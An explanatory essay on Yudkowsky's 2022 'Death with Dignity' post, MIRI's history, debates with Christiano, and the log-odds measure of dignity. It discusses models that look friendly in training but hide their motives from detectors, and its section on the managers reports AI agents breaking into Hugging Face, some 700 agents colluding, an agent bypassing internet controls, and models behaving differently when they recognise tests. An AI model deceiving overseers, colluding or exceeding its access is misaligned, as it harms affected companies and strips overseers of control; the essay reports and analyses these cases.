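# MIRI's April 2022 "Death with Dignity" post and its reception

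## MIRI, LessWrong and the months before the post

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay on the web forum LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a small American nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. It had spent most of two decades trying to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote that this effort would almost certainly fail. He proposed that his readers aim to "die with dignity" instead, and defined an action as dignified to the extent that it raises humanity's odds of survival. Within a week, other users of the forum had published essays in reply.

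Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Much of the difficulty comes from training, in which engineers adjust an enormous collection of numbers in small steps until the system's outputs score well, instead of writing its goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky worries that a system can learn to look friendly in training and then stop being friendly once it is far more capable and meets situations unlike the ones it trained on.

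People in this field often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is partly a joke and partly jargon, and the number is a subjective estimate, since there are no past cases to compute it from. The question has also spread beyond the field. According to MIRI, whose chief executive attended, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 forum on AI by asking the attendees for their P(doom).

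### MIRI up to 2017

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky first examined this assumption properly, he concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment, which he then called the "Friendly AI" problem. By its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI described itself as a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with the mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact (MIRI 2017).

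From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building communities around careful reasoning and reducing existential risk, the risk of events that would kill everyone or ruin humanity's long-term prospects. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 around a long series of his own essays on reasoning, and it grew into the place where people in this circle post arguments and research about AI. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction whose hero refuses to accept that people must die. Many who read the April post had probably come to the subject through Yudkowsky, and some of them would cite his own hero when arguing against him.

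In 2013 MIRI turned to what it calls Agent Foundations, mathematical work on what it means for something to reason and make decisions while being part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 it added another line of research, which soon took up more of its effort than anything else.

### The program that "largely failed"

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, set the strategy for the new work. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, he had passed staff management to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, to have more time for research.

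Soares and his colleagues hoped to find practical foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the standard way to train an AI system. Gradient descent measures the system's error, adjusts every number inside the system slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats. It works very well, but people mostly can't read the inner workings of the systems it produces. Soares and his colleagues wanted systems with parts that people could see into and understand. They also ran experiments on particular alignment problems. MIRI kept most of this work private.

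In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), which Bourgon wrote and published on 21 December, included a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. Soares did not claim to know why. The staff might have carried out the idea badly, the subject might be too hard, or the theory might have flaws. Part of the trouble was the project's slow pace. He saw the arrival of AGI as the field's deadline, so a project too slow to meet it was worth dropping even if it might eventually succeed.

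This admission was narrower than it can sound in retellings. Soares and others at MIRI still had some hope for the underlying theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue it while others left or moved to different experiments. Agent Foundations continued, though MIRI later acknowledged that it had not tried to expand that team. Money was not the problem. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, had received $4.38 million that year from the foundation Open Philanthropy alone, and put off its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors.

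MIRI's leadership had lost confidence in its own approach but had no replacement, and it was as pessimistic as before about the alternatives. It expected that whatever it tried next would not resemble the directions popular elsewhere. Bourgon listed some possibilities: housing a wider range of research approaches, committing to something entirely new, or carrying pieces of the old program forward in another form. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the institute as scaling back and looking for "new angles of attack". Soares described it as "regrouping" and searching for plans that might still have a shot at working, which was more hopeful than what Yudkowsky would write sixteen months later.

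### The discussion of November 2021

The regrouping lasted through 2021 and 2022. MIRI supported its existing research on a smaller scale, kept looking for a better plan, talked with other people working on AI extinction risk, and wrote down views it had previously shared mostly in conversation.

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky opened an online chat room to an invited group and offered to answer their questions. He replied under his own name, but everyone else was anonymous, even to him, because he wanted to hear what they actually thought. MIRI published the transcript, lightly edited and partly redacted, on 11 November (MIRI 2021).

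At the start, one of the participants asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the researchers within the group's influence if he were their dictator. He first answered that he didn't know. He considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone, but they could hope for a miracle and prepare for it. By a miracle he meant an unexpected way in which his model of the problem turned out to be wrong and things became easier. Preparing, he said, probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", because people who are set to do that are better placed to use a miracle if one comes. The mainline is the course of events a person thinks most likely. The phrase and the core of the argument under it were therefore public almost five months before the April post.

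The participants pressed Yudkowsky on where the difficulty lay, and he answered that it was technical. He argued that even if a careful group built AGI first, it would need an aligned AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He thought aligning such a system would take longer than the group's lead, which he put at between three months and two years. Other groups would then build AGI too, until one of them was careless. To one participant this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could simply agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that no plausible level of coordination on Earth came close to what that would take.

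Another participant asked what dying with more dignity would look like in practice, a question many readers of the April post would ask again. Yudkowsky's suggestions were tentative. More AI companies might stop publishing their results, or agree not to race. Government security people might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code was as bad as a full nuclear launch. He wasn't sure any of this could happen, and without technical progress none of it would be enough. He was more definite about wanting the ability to run sizable machine-learning projects in secret with a handful of trusted people, which he lacked. He thought any world that got a miracle would plausibly need that ability to exploit it, so he wanted to build it now, and he discussed whether DeepMind, Anthropic or the newly formed alignment group Redwood Research could host such projects. This was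 his most concrete example of how to prepare for an unknown miracle.

Yudkowsky was wary of stirring up public fear of AI research, which he expected to backfire by pushing the technology into government hands. A participant pointed out that public dislike had surely held back genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky did not find this encouraging, because the public's reaction had blocked good uses along with bad ones. MIRI moved far from this position in 2023, when it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

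In the same conversation he harshly criticized his own field. He thought almost everyone in it was avoiding the hard problems in favor of projects sure to end in a paper. He believed the foundational ideas of Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, were all wrong, but credited him with at least trying to have some. Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, was in his view doing important work that would achieve far too little, far too late. He named both men in the opening paragraphs of the April post and judged their work in much the same way.

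MIRI added two prefaces to the transcript. One quotes Soares, who put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. In the other, Yudkowsky passes on a caution from Andrew Critch, a fellow researcher, that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling because people who think cooperation is impossible won't attempt it. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that he believed some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that his pessimism was about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. Critch's caution is an early version of the main complaint against the April post.

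### The published dialogues

Throughout the same autumn, Yudkowsky debated people who disagreed with him, and MIRI released the logs one after another. Bensinger collected these informal chats and lightly edited them for LessWrong as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, also titled *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The participants included Richard Ngo, who had by then joined OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center.

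Ngo and Yudkowsky began in September by discussing how hard alignment is. The exchanges with Christiano, the first of which MIRI (2021) published on 22 November, were about "takeoff", the pace at which AI would go from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. Yudkowsky held the "hard" view. As MIRI summarizes it in its index to the series, nobody yet knows how to build AGI or how far off it is, and when someone works it out, the result will probably come as a surprise and very quickly reach a level at which it could save or destroy the world. This matters for his pessimism because a slow takeoff would give people time to notice and fix mistakes.

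The last dialogue, MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), came out on 2 March. It covered why a system's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behavior does. An open question-and-answer session on LessWrong followed, with Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah due to take part.

That publication came thirty days before the April post. Readers who had worked through the logs had seen Yudkowsky defend his views at length against capable opponents, and would have found little surprising in the post's forecast. Readers new to his views got the conclusions without most of the reasoning. The post gives Christiano's life's work one sentence, for example. Yudkowsky did not publish a long list of his reasons until June, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".

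### The post itself

The post's timestamp on LessWrong is 00:43 UTC on 2 April 2022, which was 17:43 on 1 April in California. Yudkowsky treats 1 April as the date in the text. The site estimates the reading time at 18 minutes. The post begins as a continuous essay, then Yudkowsky answers six numbered questions from an imaginary reader, several of which have a string of increasingly exasperated follow-ups.

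The essay opens by claiming that humanity isn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Yudkowsky puts the chance of survival so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%". Because that is not very motivating, he suggests measuring success by dignity, on a scale where doubling the chance still counts as progress. He then answers a series of questions. He says that dying with dignity does not mean giving up, but that it rules out public hysteria, lying to keep people calm, and staking everything on an improbable scheme because all is lost otherwise. He grants that plain talk about doom may drive some people to do unhelpful things, but thinks silence is worse. The final question is whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke, and he answers it teasingly.

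LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Established users' votes count for more than newcomers', so a post's karma is not the number of people who liked it. Copies of the site's archive listings made at different times show the post with between 354 and 381 points, the lowest figure being from 2025, and with 546 or 547 comments.

The score also needs some caution because Yudkowsky posted during an experiment in which votes earned their recipients a dollar a point. The site's team had announced it on the morning of 1 April, in *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)*, and extended it to a week the next day. An essay about the cost of college that went up the same day as his post has about as many points. Votes on the comments are hard to read too, because a single vote had to express both whether a comment was worth reading and whether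 the voter agreed with it. The site was testing other voting systems, as *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022) records, but separate votes for agreement reached all new comment threads only on 24 June, after most of this argument had taken place.

The number of comments is the better sign of how readers responded to the post. The college essay drew 41. Among the fifty highest-scoring LessWrong posts of 2022, only Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" drew more comments than "Death With Dignity".

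## The claim that survival was nearly out of reach

The post opens with a forecast, told as a short story, in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is building an AI system that will kill everyone. Yudkowsky first explains why he expects existing research not to prevent this. He writes that MIRI didn't solve alignment and "at least knows that it didn't", and that Christiano's schemes have no chance of working before DeepMind destroys the world. He expects Olah's work on understanding what happens inside neural networks to produce, at best, a very speculative warning that a system in training might be planning to deceive the people who run it.

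The managers ask what they should do about it. Whoever raised the warning has no answer, since noticing that a system may be planning to kill you doesn't tell you how to build one that won't. So the managers carry on. Yudkowsky gives them three excuses: nobody is certain that the system really has the intention or would act on it, other companies are close behind, and if the gloomiest people are right then nothing would help anyway. Soon the warning sign disappears. Yudkowsky adds that persuading the managers would not be enough, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world "a year(?) later".

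### The research he ruled out

Christiano's work starts from the worry that people will eventually be unable to judge what an AI system has done. He helped develop the idea of having two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's tricks. Another idea he helped develop is to break a hard question into smaller ones that a person with AI assistants can check.

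In December 2021 his organization described a related puzzle. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but if its makers trained it to give answers that look right to people watching the camera, it has learned to say the diamond is still there. Christiano and his colleagues wanted a training method that would reliably get the honest answer, but they had not found one. In the April post, Yudkowsky calls the schemes incredibly complicated and says they won't be ready, but he names no flaw in any of these ideas.

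Researchers in interpretability, Olah's field, try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network are doing. They look for patterns in tensors, the large arrays that store those numbers, that match something a person can name, such as a curve in a picture. Yudkowsky complains, as in the November discussion, that this work is too slow. Reading an intention or a plan is much harder than finding a curve, and the systems keep changing. In his story, the engineers recompiled the system three weeks before the warning and have been training it for 20 days. He also imagines a sadder version in which a method might have worked, but the newest tensors are in a slightly different format and nobody has time to adapt the method.

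### Why looking friendly may not mean being friendly

In a single sentence of the post, Yudkowsky writes that an "outer loss function" that enforces the appearance of friendliness won't give a system lasting friendly motives of its own.

A loss function is the formula that scores a system's output during training, with lower scores being better. It is "outer" because engineers choose it and apply it from outside the system. They don't directly choose the system's motives, which are whatever the many small adjustments during training happen to produce. Suppose human raters score how friendly each answer looks. A system that cares about people would do well, but so would a system with some other aim that has worked out what raters like and gives it to them for as long as that is useful. Both systems give the same answers and get the same scores, so the scores don't lead training to favor the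 first over the second.

The two behave differently only when the situation changes. A much more capable system will meet situations outside its training distribution (the range it met in training), including ones where it could act against people and get away with it. Engineers can't easily train on that case, because they would have to give the system a real chance to take over, then survive its attempt in order to correct it.

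This shows that friendly behavior in training is weak evidence about motives. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that you *will not* get the friendly system. To support this, he needs a reason to think that training usually produces the wrong motives, and he doesn't give one in the April post.

### What he argued and what he asserted

The best-supported step in the story is that detecting a problem is different from fixing it. The managers' excuses are believable, but Yudkowsky offers no example of a company behaving this way. He simply asserts that Christiano's work will fail, that training produces the wrong motives, and that Facebook would follow within about a year. He gives no dates for these events.

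Yudkowsky argues against expecting a miracle by comparing alignment to rocketry. When engineers are badly wrong about rocketry, the prototype usually explodes sooner, in a way they hadn't foreseen, rather than landing on target using half the fuel. He expects surprises in alignment to go the same way, because a safe outcome needs many things to go right at once.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay from the same year, says the April post "didn't really have substantial arguments in it" and takes its influence as a sign of how much weight readers give Yudkowsky's opinions. This criticism is mostly fair to the post read alone, but less fair to Yudkowsky given the published dialogues. The essay also grants that his next long post did contain arguments.

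### The list he published in June

Yudkowsky (2022) set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin* on 5 June. He was unhappy with the result, which he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He explained that people have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and that some get loudly upset if he doesn't start with theirs. He published the list because the alternative was publishing nothing.

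Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that meets even a low standard of alignment. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reader's reorganized version, explains that an AI counts as aligned here if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's central argument is that people have to align a dangerously powerful AI on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn by failing, and they can fail safely with a weak AI system. A serious failure with a system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave no chance to try again, so whatever they learned on weak systems has to carry over correctly to a strong one. In the comments on the April post he had made the same point with *Groundhog Day*, the film in which a man relives one day until he gets it right. Yudkowsky wrote that with unlimited restarts he could obviously solve alignment, and so could Soares or Christiano. Possibly even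 Yann LeCun, a Facebook researcher known for dismissing these worries, could do it after the first five or so failures had broken his optimism. With a single restart, Yudkowsky didn't see how to win. He thought alignment was possible, but that people would get only one attempt at something that normally takes many.

He also gives the missing reason for thinking that training produces the wrong motives. Natural selection "trained" human beings on a simple score, the number of copies of their genes they passed on, but it produced creatures who want food, sex and company and who invented contraception. One reader used the same example to argue the reverse, replying that human beings are the only general intelligences anyone has found, so a theory of alignment has to account for how their values turned out. Evolution is also only one case, and it differs from training in many ways. For example,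 selection cannot inspect a brain or change what it rewards halfway through. The example makes the worry reasonable but doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is.

*AGI Ruin* also explains why the warning sign in the April story soon vanishes. If engineers keep adjusting a system until a detector for dangerous thoughts goes quiet, the result looks like progress from outside, whether they have removed the thoughts or taught the system to think them in a form that the detector misses.

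A later essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, acknowledges that the list emphasizes open technical problems over the basics. The essay starts with a simpler claim, that an AI that reached human-level ability in science and engineering would vastly outperform people immediately or very soon afterwards. The one-attempt argument depends heavily on this hard-takeoff view.

### Christiano's reply

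Christiano answered the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He opened with 19 points of agreement, some of them substantial. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon. He doubts there will be a strong consensus about the danger until these systems pose a meaningful risk every year. Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way, much like the managers in the April story who hear the warning and carry on.

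He disagrees mostly about the engineering. He thinks Yudkowsky's emphasis on the first critical try understates what people can learn from non-critical tries. An AI system may attempt deception before it is good at it, and its makers would then catch it and could study the attempt. He also thinks Yudkowsky treats "this approach doesn't obviously solve alignment" as if it meant "this approach is doomed", and that his arguments for a very fast takeoff are too imprecise to justify his confidence.

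Two of Christiano's objections bear directly on the April forecast. He thought recent results suggested that neural networks might be much more readable than Yudkowsky believed, in which case interpretability could give more than a speculative hint. He also pointed out that research succeeds if any one approach works, so anyone nearly certain of failure has to rule out everything researchers might come up with over the coming decades, possibly with help from AI systems that are safe enough to use. The rocket comparison doesn't answer this objection well. It explains why any one design will probably fail, but rocket engineers did reach orbit after many designs. Yudkowsky's reply has to be that alignment researchers won't get that many launches, which returns the argument to how much they can learn from the safe tries.

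In the discussion, Christiano put the risk of losing control through this route at about 20%, rather than 99.99%, and considered extinction somewhat less likely. *Success without dignity* later sketched one way things might go well, splitting the problem into stopping misaligned AI of roughly human ability and then keeping AI aligned beyond that level. Its author thinks that once people have aligned systems of roughly human ability, the world will probably change so much that almost any outcome becomes possible. Yudkowsky's forecast leaves almost no room for this middle stage.

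### What "0%" meant

Yudkowsky must have been rounding when he wrote of doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", since doubling zero achieves nothing. A chance of 0.01%, for example, doubles to 0.02%, and both are 0% to the nearest whole number. He also imagines a desperate alignment scheme whose odds look "more like 0.1% than 0" to the last sane people, and he counts that as an improvement. This suggests that he thought the true figure was below 0.1%, but he never gave one.

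A commenter named Raemon wrote that he had no idea whether Yudkowsky meant a survival probability of something like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, said that one in a billion was far too low and that he wouldn't believe Yudkowsky if he claimed it. One in 100,000 was also a lot lower than Bensinger's own estimate, but it didn't strike him as an obvious misunderstanding.

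### Where the pessimism came from

A commenter using the name Not Relevant asked for something more useful than a single number. He wanted Yudkowsky to give rough estimates for three separate questions:

- When will AGI arrive?
- By then, will researchers have an alignment method that seems about 90% likely to work on a system slightly above human level?
- If they do, will everyone building AGI use that method or one equally promising?

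The second and third answers depend on the first, because more time helps with both. Two people can give the same chance of survival for very different reasons. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI arrives within ten years, in which case nobody survives. In the other 10% of cases, she gives researchers a 40% chance of finding a method and the world a 50% chance of adopting it. Her chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%. Bob thinks the timing makes no difference. He gives researchers a 4% chance of finding a method and the world a 50% chance of adopting it, so he also gets 2%. If governments could delay AGI by a decade, Ann's estimate would rise to 20% and Bob's would stay at 2%. On these estimates, Ann should campaign for delay, while Bob should look for new ideas in alignment.

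Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky was probably more like Bob. He didn't know Yudkowsky's numbers, but thought Yudkowsky was more confident that alignment is hard than that AGI is near. He also quoted an earlier dialogue in which Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".

Not Relevant accepted that alignment was hard and that many people were working on the wrong parts of it, but he still didn't see how anyone put the odds of survival below 1%. By his count, the field had tried fewer than 500 people in its whole history, so a hundredfold increase ought to turn up some exceptional ones. To dismiss that, Yudkowsky would need a different kind of argument, such as evidence that alignment takes a long chain of discoveries, each depending on the last, so that extra people couldn't speed it up. This was the most useful challenge in the thread, because readers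 would have learned from an answer which kind of work could still change Yudkowsky's mind. A week or so later, Not Relevant had come to think that AGI was most likely 5 to 15 years away, which made his own outlook more like Ann's.

### The managers in practice

Yudkowsky's story about the managers is the part of his forecast that events have begun to test. In September 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a close match for his speculative warning in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the model's release, they had looked inside it and found internal patterns linked to recognizing that it was in a test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Yudkowsky had expected interpretability to produce this kind of ambiguous sign, and Anthropic released the model.

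The warnings of 2026 were much less ambiguous. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the testing group METR (2026) counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. People discovered this without having to interpret the models' internals. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

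OpenAI's managers did pause part of the training of the company's latest models for two weeks, Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, then restarted it. On 1 September it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Two days later it began giving customers access, with restrictions on that ability.

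Later that month, an agent in another training run bypassed the controls on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other work that let its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Dropping the release is the clearest evidence against Yudkowsky's story, because OpenAI gave up a product over test results without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

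So the managers were more cautious than Yudkowsky predicted, at least for weeks at a time. His point about rivals has held up better. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's published policy now contains nearly the same excuse that Yudkowsky wrote for his managers. Two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its model, Google announced its new model Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first.

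Yudkowsky also predicted that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were repeating part of the warning. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Coordination on speed requires other companies to agree, and Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Yudkowsky had cast Zuckerberg's company, Meta (formerly Facebook), as the one that would carry on after the others stopped, but Zuckerberg also said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

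None of this shows what would happen in the last stage, because no company has had to decide whether to abandon a system that it suspected could kill everyone. No leading laboratory has stopped for good either, so nobody knows how long a rival would take to build such a system instead. OpenAI restarted its August run under tighter controls. These limit what a system can do if its motives are bad, but Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody knew how to give a system good motives.

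### How far he was from everyone else

*MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* puts MIRI's estimate of the chance of doom at around 99% and says almost everyone else disagrees, including others who work on alignment. The gap with AI researchers in general is wider still. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They answered in late 2023, before the events in the previous few paragraphs, and many of them don't work on alignment. Their estimates are far lower than Yudkowsky's,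 though still far above the risk most people would accept from a bridge or an aircraft.

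## Dignity as a measure of survival odds

Yudkowsky proposed dignity as a measure because people who share his forecast will see little reason to bother if they judge their work by the percentage points it adds to the chance of survival. When an imaginary reader in the post asks what units dignity comes in, he replies that they are "over humanity's log odds of survival". He says this partly as a joke, but it is a proper definition, and much of the technical discussion in the comments was about whether it is a good one. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted the log-odds goal for the sake of argument and objected only to the mindset attached to it, which he found demotivating.

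### Odds, bits and the curve

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance means odds of 1, an 80% chance means odds of 4, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1/999. Log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one unit, a bit. If a project raises humanity's chance of survival from p₁ to p₂, then:

dignity gained = log₂[p₂/(1 − p₂)] − log₂[p₁/(1 − p₁)]

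A project that raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log odds from about −9.96 to −8.96, a gain of one bit. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 66.7% also gains one bit, because the odds go from 1 to 2 and the log odds from 0 to 1, but its gain in percentage points is about 167 times larger.

Log odds can be any number, however large or negative, while probabilities have to fit between 0 and 1. Plotting one against the other gives an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. This is Yudkowsky's "logistic success curve", and he places Earth in its basement. The effect of one extra bit depends on the starting point:

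| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A gain of one percentage point is worth about 0.06 bits to someone who puts the chance of survival at 50%. It is worth about 3.5 bits to someone who puts it at 0.1%, because going from 0.1% to 1.1% makes survival eleven times as likely.

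On this scale, Yudkowsky's joke about going "from 0% to 0%" can describe a gain of a full bit, if the chance of survival doubles from a value that is tiny but not zero. A chance of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, which no finite number of bits would change. The starting chance has to be tiny because doubling a chance roughly doubles the odds only when the chance is small. Doubling a 40% chance to 80% multiplies the odds by six, a gain of about 2.6 bits, and doubling a 50% chance would make survival certain.

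Yudkowsky's imaginary reader then asks whether enough bits would mean that nobody dies. In principle, they would. Ten bits would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to slightly over 50%. But Yudkowsky expects a handful of projects to contribute "a few more bits", and he expects a lot of bad news alongside them. Three bits would raise the same 0.1% chance to 0.8%.

### How an optimist and a pessimist can agree

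One commenter, almost certainly Christiano, rejected most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but approved of counting progress in bits. The commenter used 20% as his own figure for the risk of doom, close to the estimate Christiano gave in June, and Raemon called the explanation "Paul's".

Raemon had asked what log odds added, since nobody's argument about the chances of success seemed rigorous enough for the arithmetic to matter. Christiano answered with an example. Suppose researchers solve a problem that he and Yudkowsky both consider very important, such as understanding the alien way an AI system represents what it knows. The diamond puzzle from Christiano's own organization is one such problem. If the solution is practical and suggests ways to attack other hard problems, Christiano's estimate of doom might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to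 98%.

These reactions nearly match when measured in bits, though they sound far apart when stated as changes in risk. Christiano thinks the work has halved the risk, which raises his estimate of the odds of survival from 4 to 9, a gain of about 1.17 bits. Yudkowsky thinks it has cut the risk by about a hundredth, which raises his estimate from 1/99 to 1/49, a gain of about 1.01 bits. Christiano concluded that they were arguing about how doomed everyone is anyway, and much less about how much a given success would help.

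The reason is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. In its odds form, evidence multiplies the odds by a number that doesn't depend on the starting odds. A discovery that is four times as likely in a world that will survive as in one that won't adds two bits to everyone's log odds of survival, taking a pessimist from 1% to about 4% and an optimist from 80% to about 94%.

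Another commenter illustrated this with a combination lock in the dark, where nobody can see how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 narrows ten possibilities to one, which is about 3.32 bits of progress. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials expects to need 6.64 more bits, and someone who thinks it has ten expects to need 29.88 more, but they can still agree on the progress made so far. This example uses the logarithm of the probability rather than of the odds. The two are almost the same while success is unlikely, but they diverge as it becomes likely, and finding the last digit makes success certain, which means infinite log odds.

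A third illustration makes the point without logarithms. Survivors of a plane crash in the ocean know that the shore is to the west, but not how far. An optimist who thinks it is just over the horizon and a pessimist who thinks it is a thousand miles away can agree on how far they have swum, and that they should keep swimming west.

Unlike the swimmers, alignment researchers often disagree about which direction to go. Yudkowsky thought the ideas behind Christiano's main line of work were wrong, so he would have given much of it close to zero bits on any scale. Counting in bits removes disagreement that comes from different starting points, but not disagreement about which research is progress, which was the larger part of the argument between the two men. Christiano's 99% and 98% were also his own guesses at how Yudkowsky would react to a success that hasn't happened.

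Thomas Kwa offered a more exact version. He assumed that alignment works if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold, and that this quality is unknown in advance but follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution. The log odds of success are then the average quality minus the threshold, divided by a measure of the spread. Improving the average quality by a given amount therefore adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold is.

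This agreement depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, an improvement of half a standard deviation takes someone at 50% to about 69%, a gain of 1.2 bits. The same improvement takes someone at 0.1% to about 0.48%, a gain of 2.3 bits. The pessimist would give the same research almost twice as much dignity as the optimist would. Nobody knows which shape is right, so the agreement is only a reasonable approximation.

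### What goes wrong when you average

A commenter found the idea interesting but called it incoherent, because it conflicts with a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a person whose choices under uncertainty meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing the average value of some score attached to outcomes. Here the outcomes are survival and extinction, and if they score 1 and 0, the average score is the probability of survival. Log odds aren't a score attached to either outcome, because they depend on how likely somebody thinks survival is. This causes problems when that likelihood is itself uncertain.

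Suppose plan A gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, while plan B depends on a coin flip, with a 0.1% chance on heads and a 1% chance on tails. Plan B's overall chance is 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer it. But the log odds of plan B's two results are about −9.96 and −6.63, which average −8.30, equivalent to a 0.32% chance. Plan A's log odds are −7.64, so a person who maximizes average log odds would pick A, even though it gives a lower chance of survival.

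Which option wins also depends on whether you average before or after taking log odds, even though the options themselves are the same. If you average the coin's two survival probabilities to get 0.55% and then take log odds, B wins. If you take the log odds for each outcome and then average them, A wins.

The same flaw can make people avoid information. Suppose you have already chosen B, and somebody offers to tell you for free how the coin landed. Beforehand, your chance of survival is 0.55%, or −7.50 in log odds. Afterwards your log odds will be either −9.96 or −6.63, so you expect to lose about 0.8 bits on average by listening, although listening doesn't affect whether you survive. Someone following the rule would refuse to listen, and would even accept a slightly lower chance of survival to avoid hearing the answer. This is bad advice for researchers, whose job is largely to find out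 how hard the problem is.

Above 50% the bias reverses, and a person who maximizes average log odds becomes too willing to gamble instead of too cautious. For example, a coin flip between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of survival averages 99.45%, which is worse than a definite 99.5%. But the flip's average log odds correspond to about 99.68%, so a person following the rule would choose it.

The commenter also asked which kinds of uncertainty the rule covers. Whether some approach to alignment can work may be a fixed fact that people don't yet know, while a political accident ten years from now may be a matter of chance. Anyone who averages log odds has to decide which uncertainties to average over and which to combine into a single probability, and that choice can change the recommendation.

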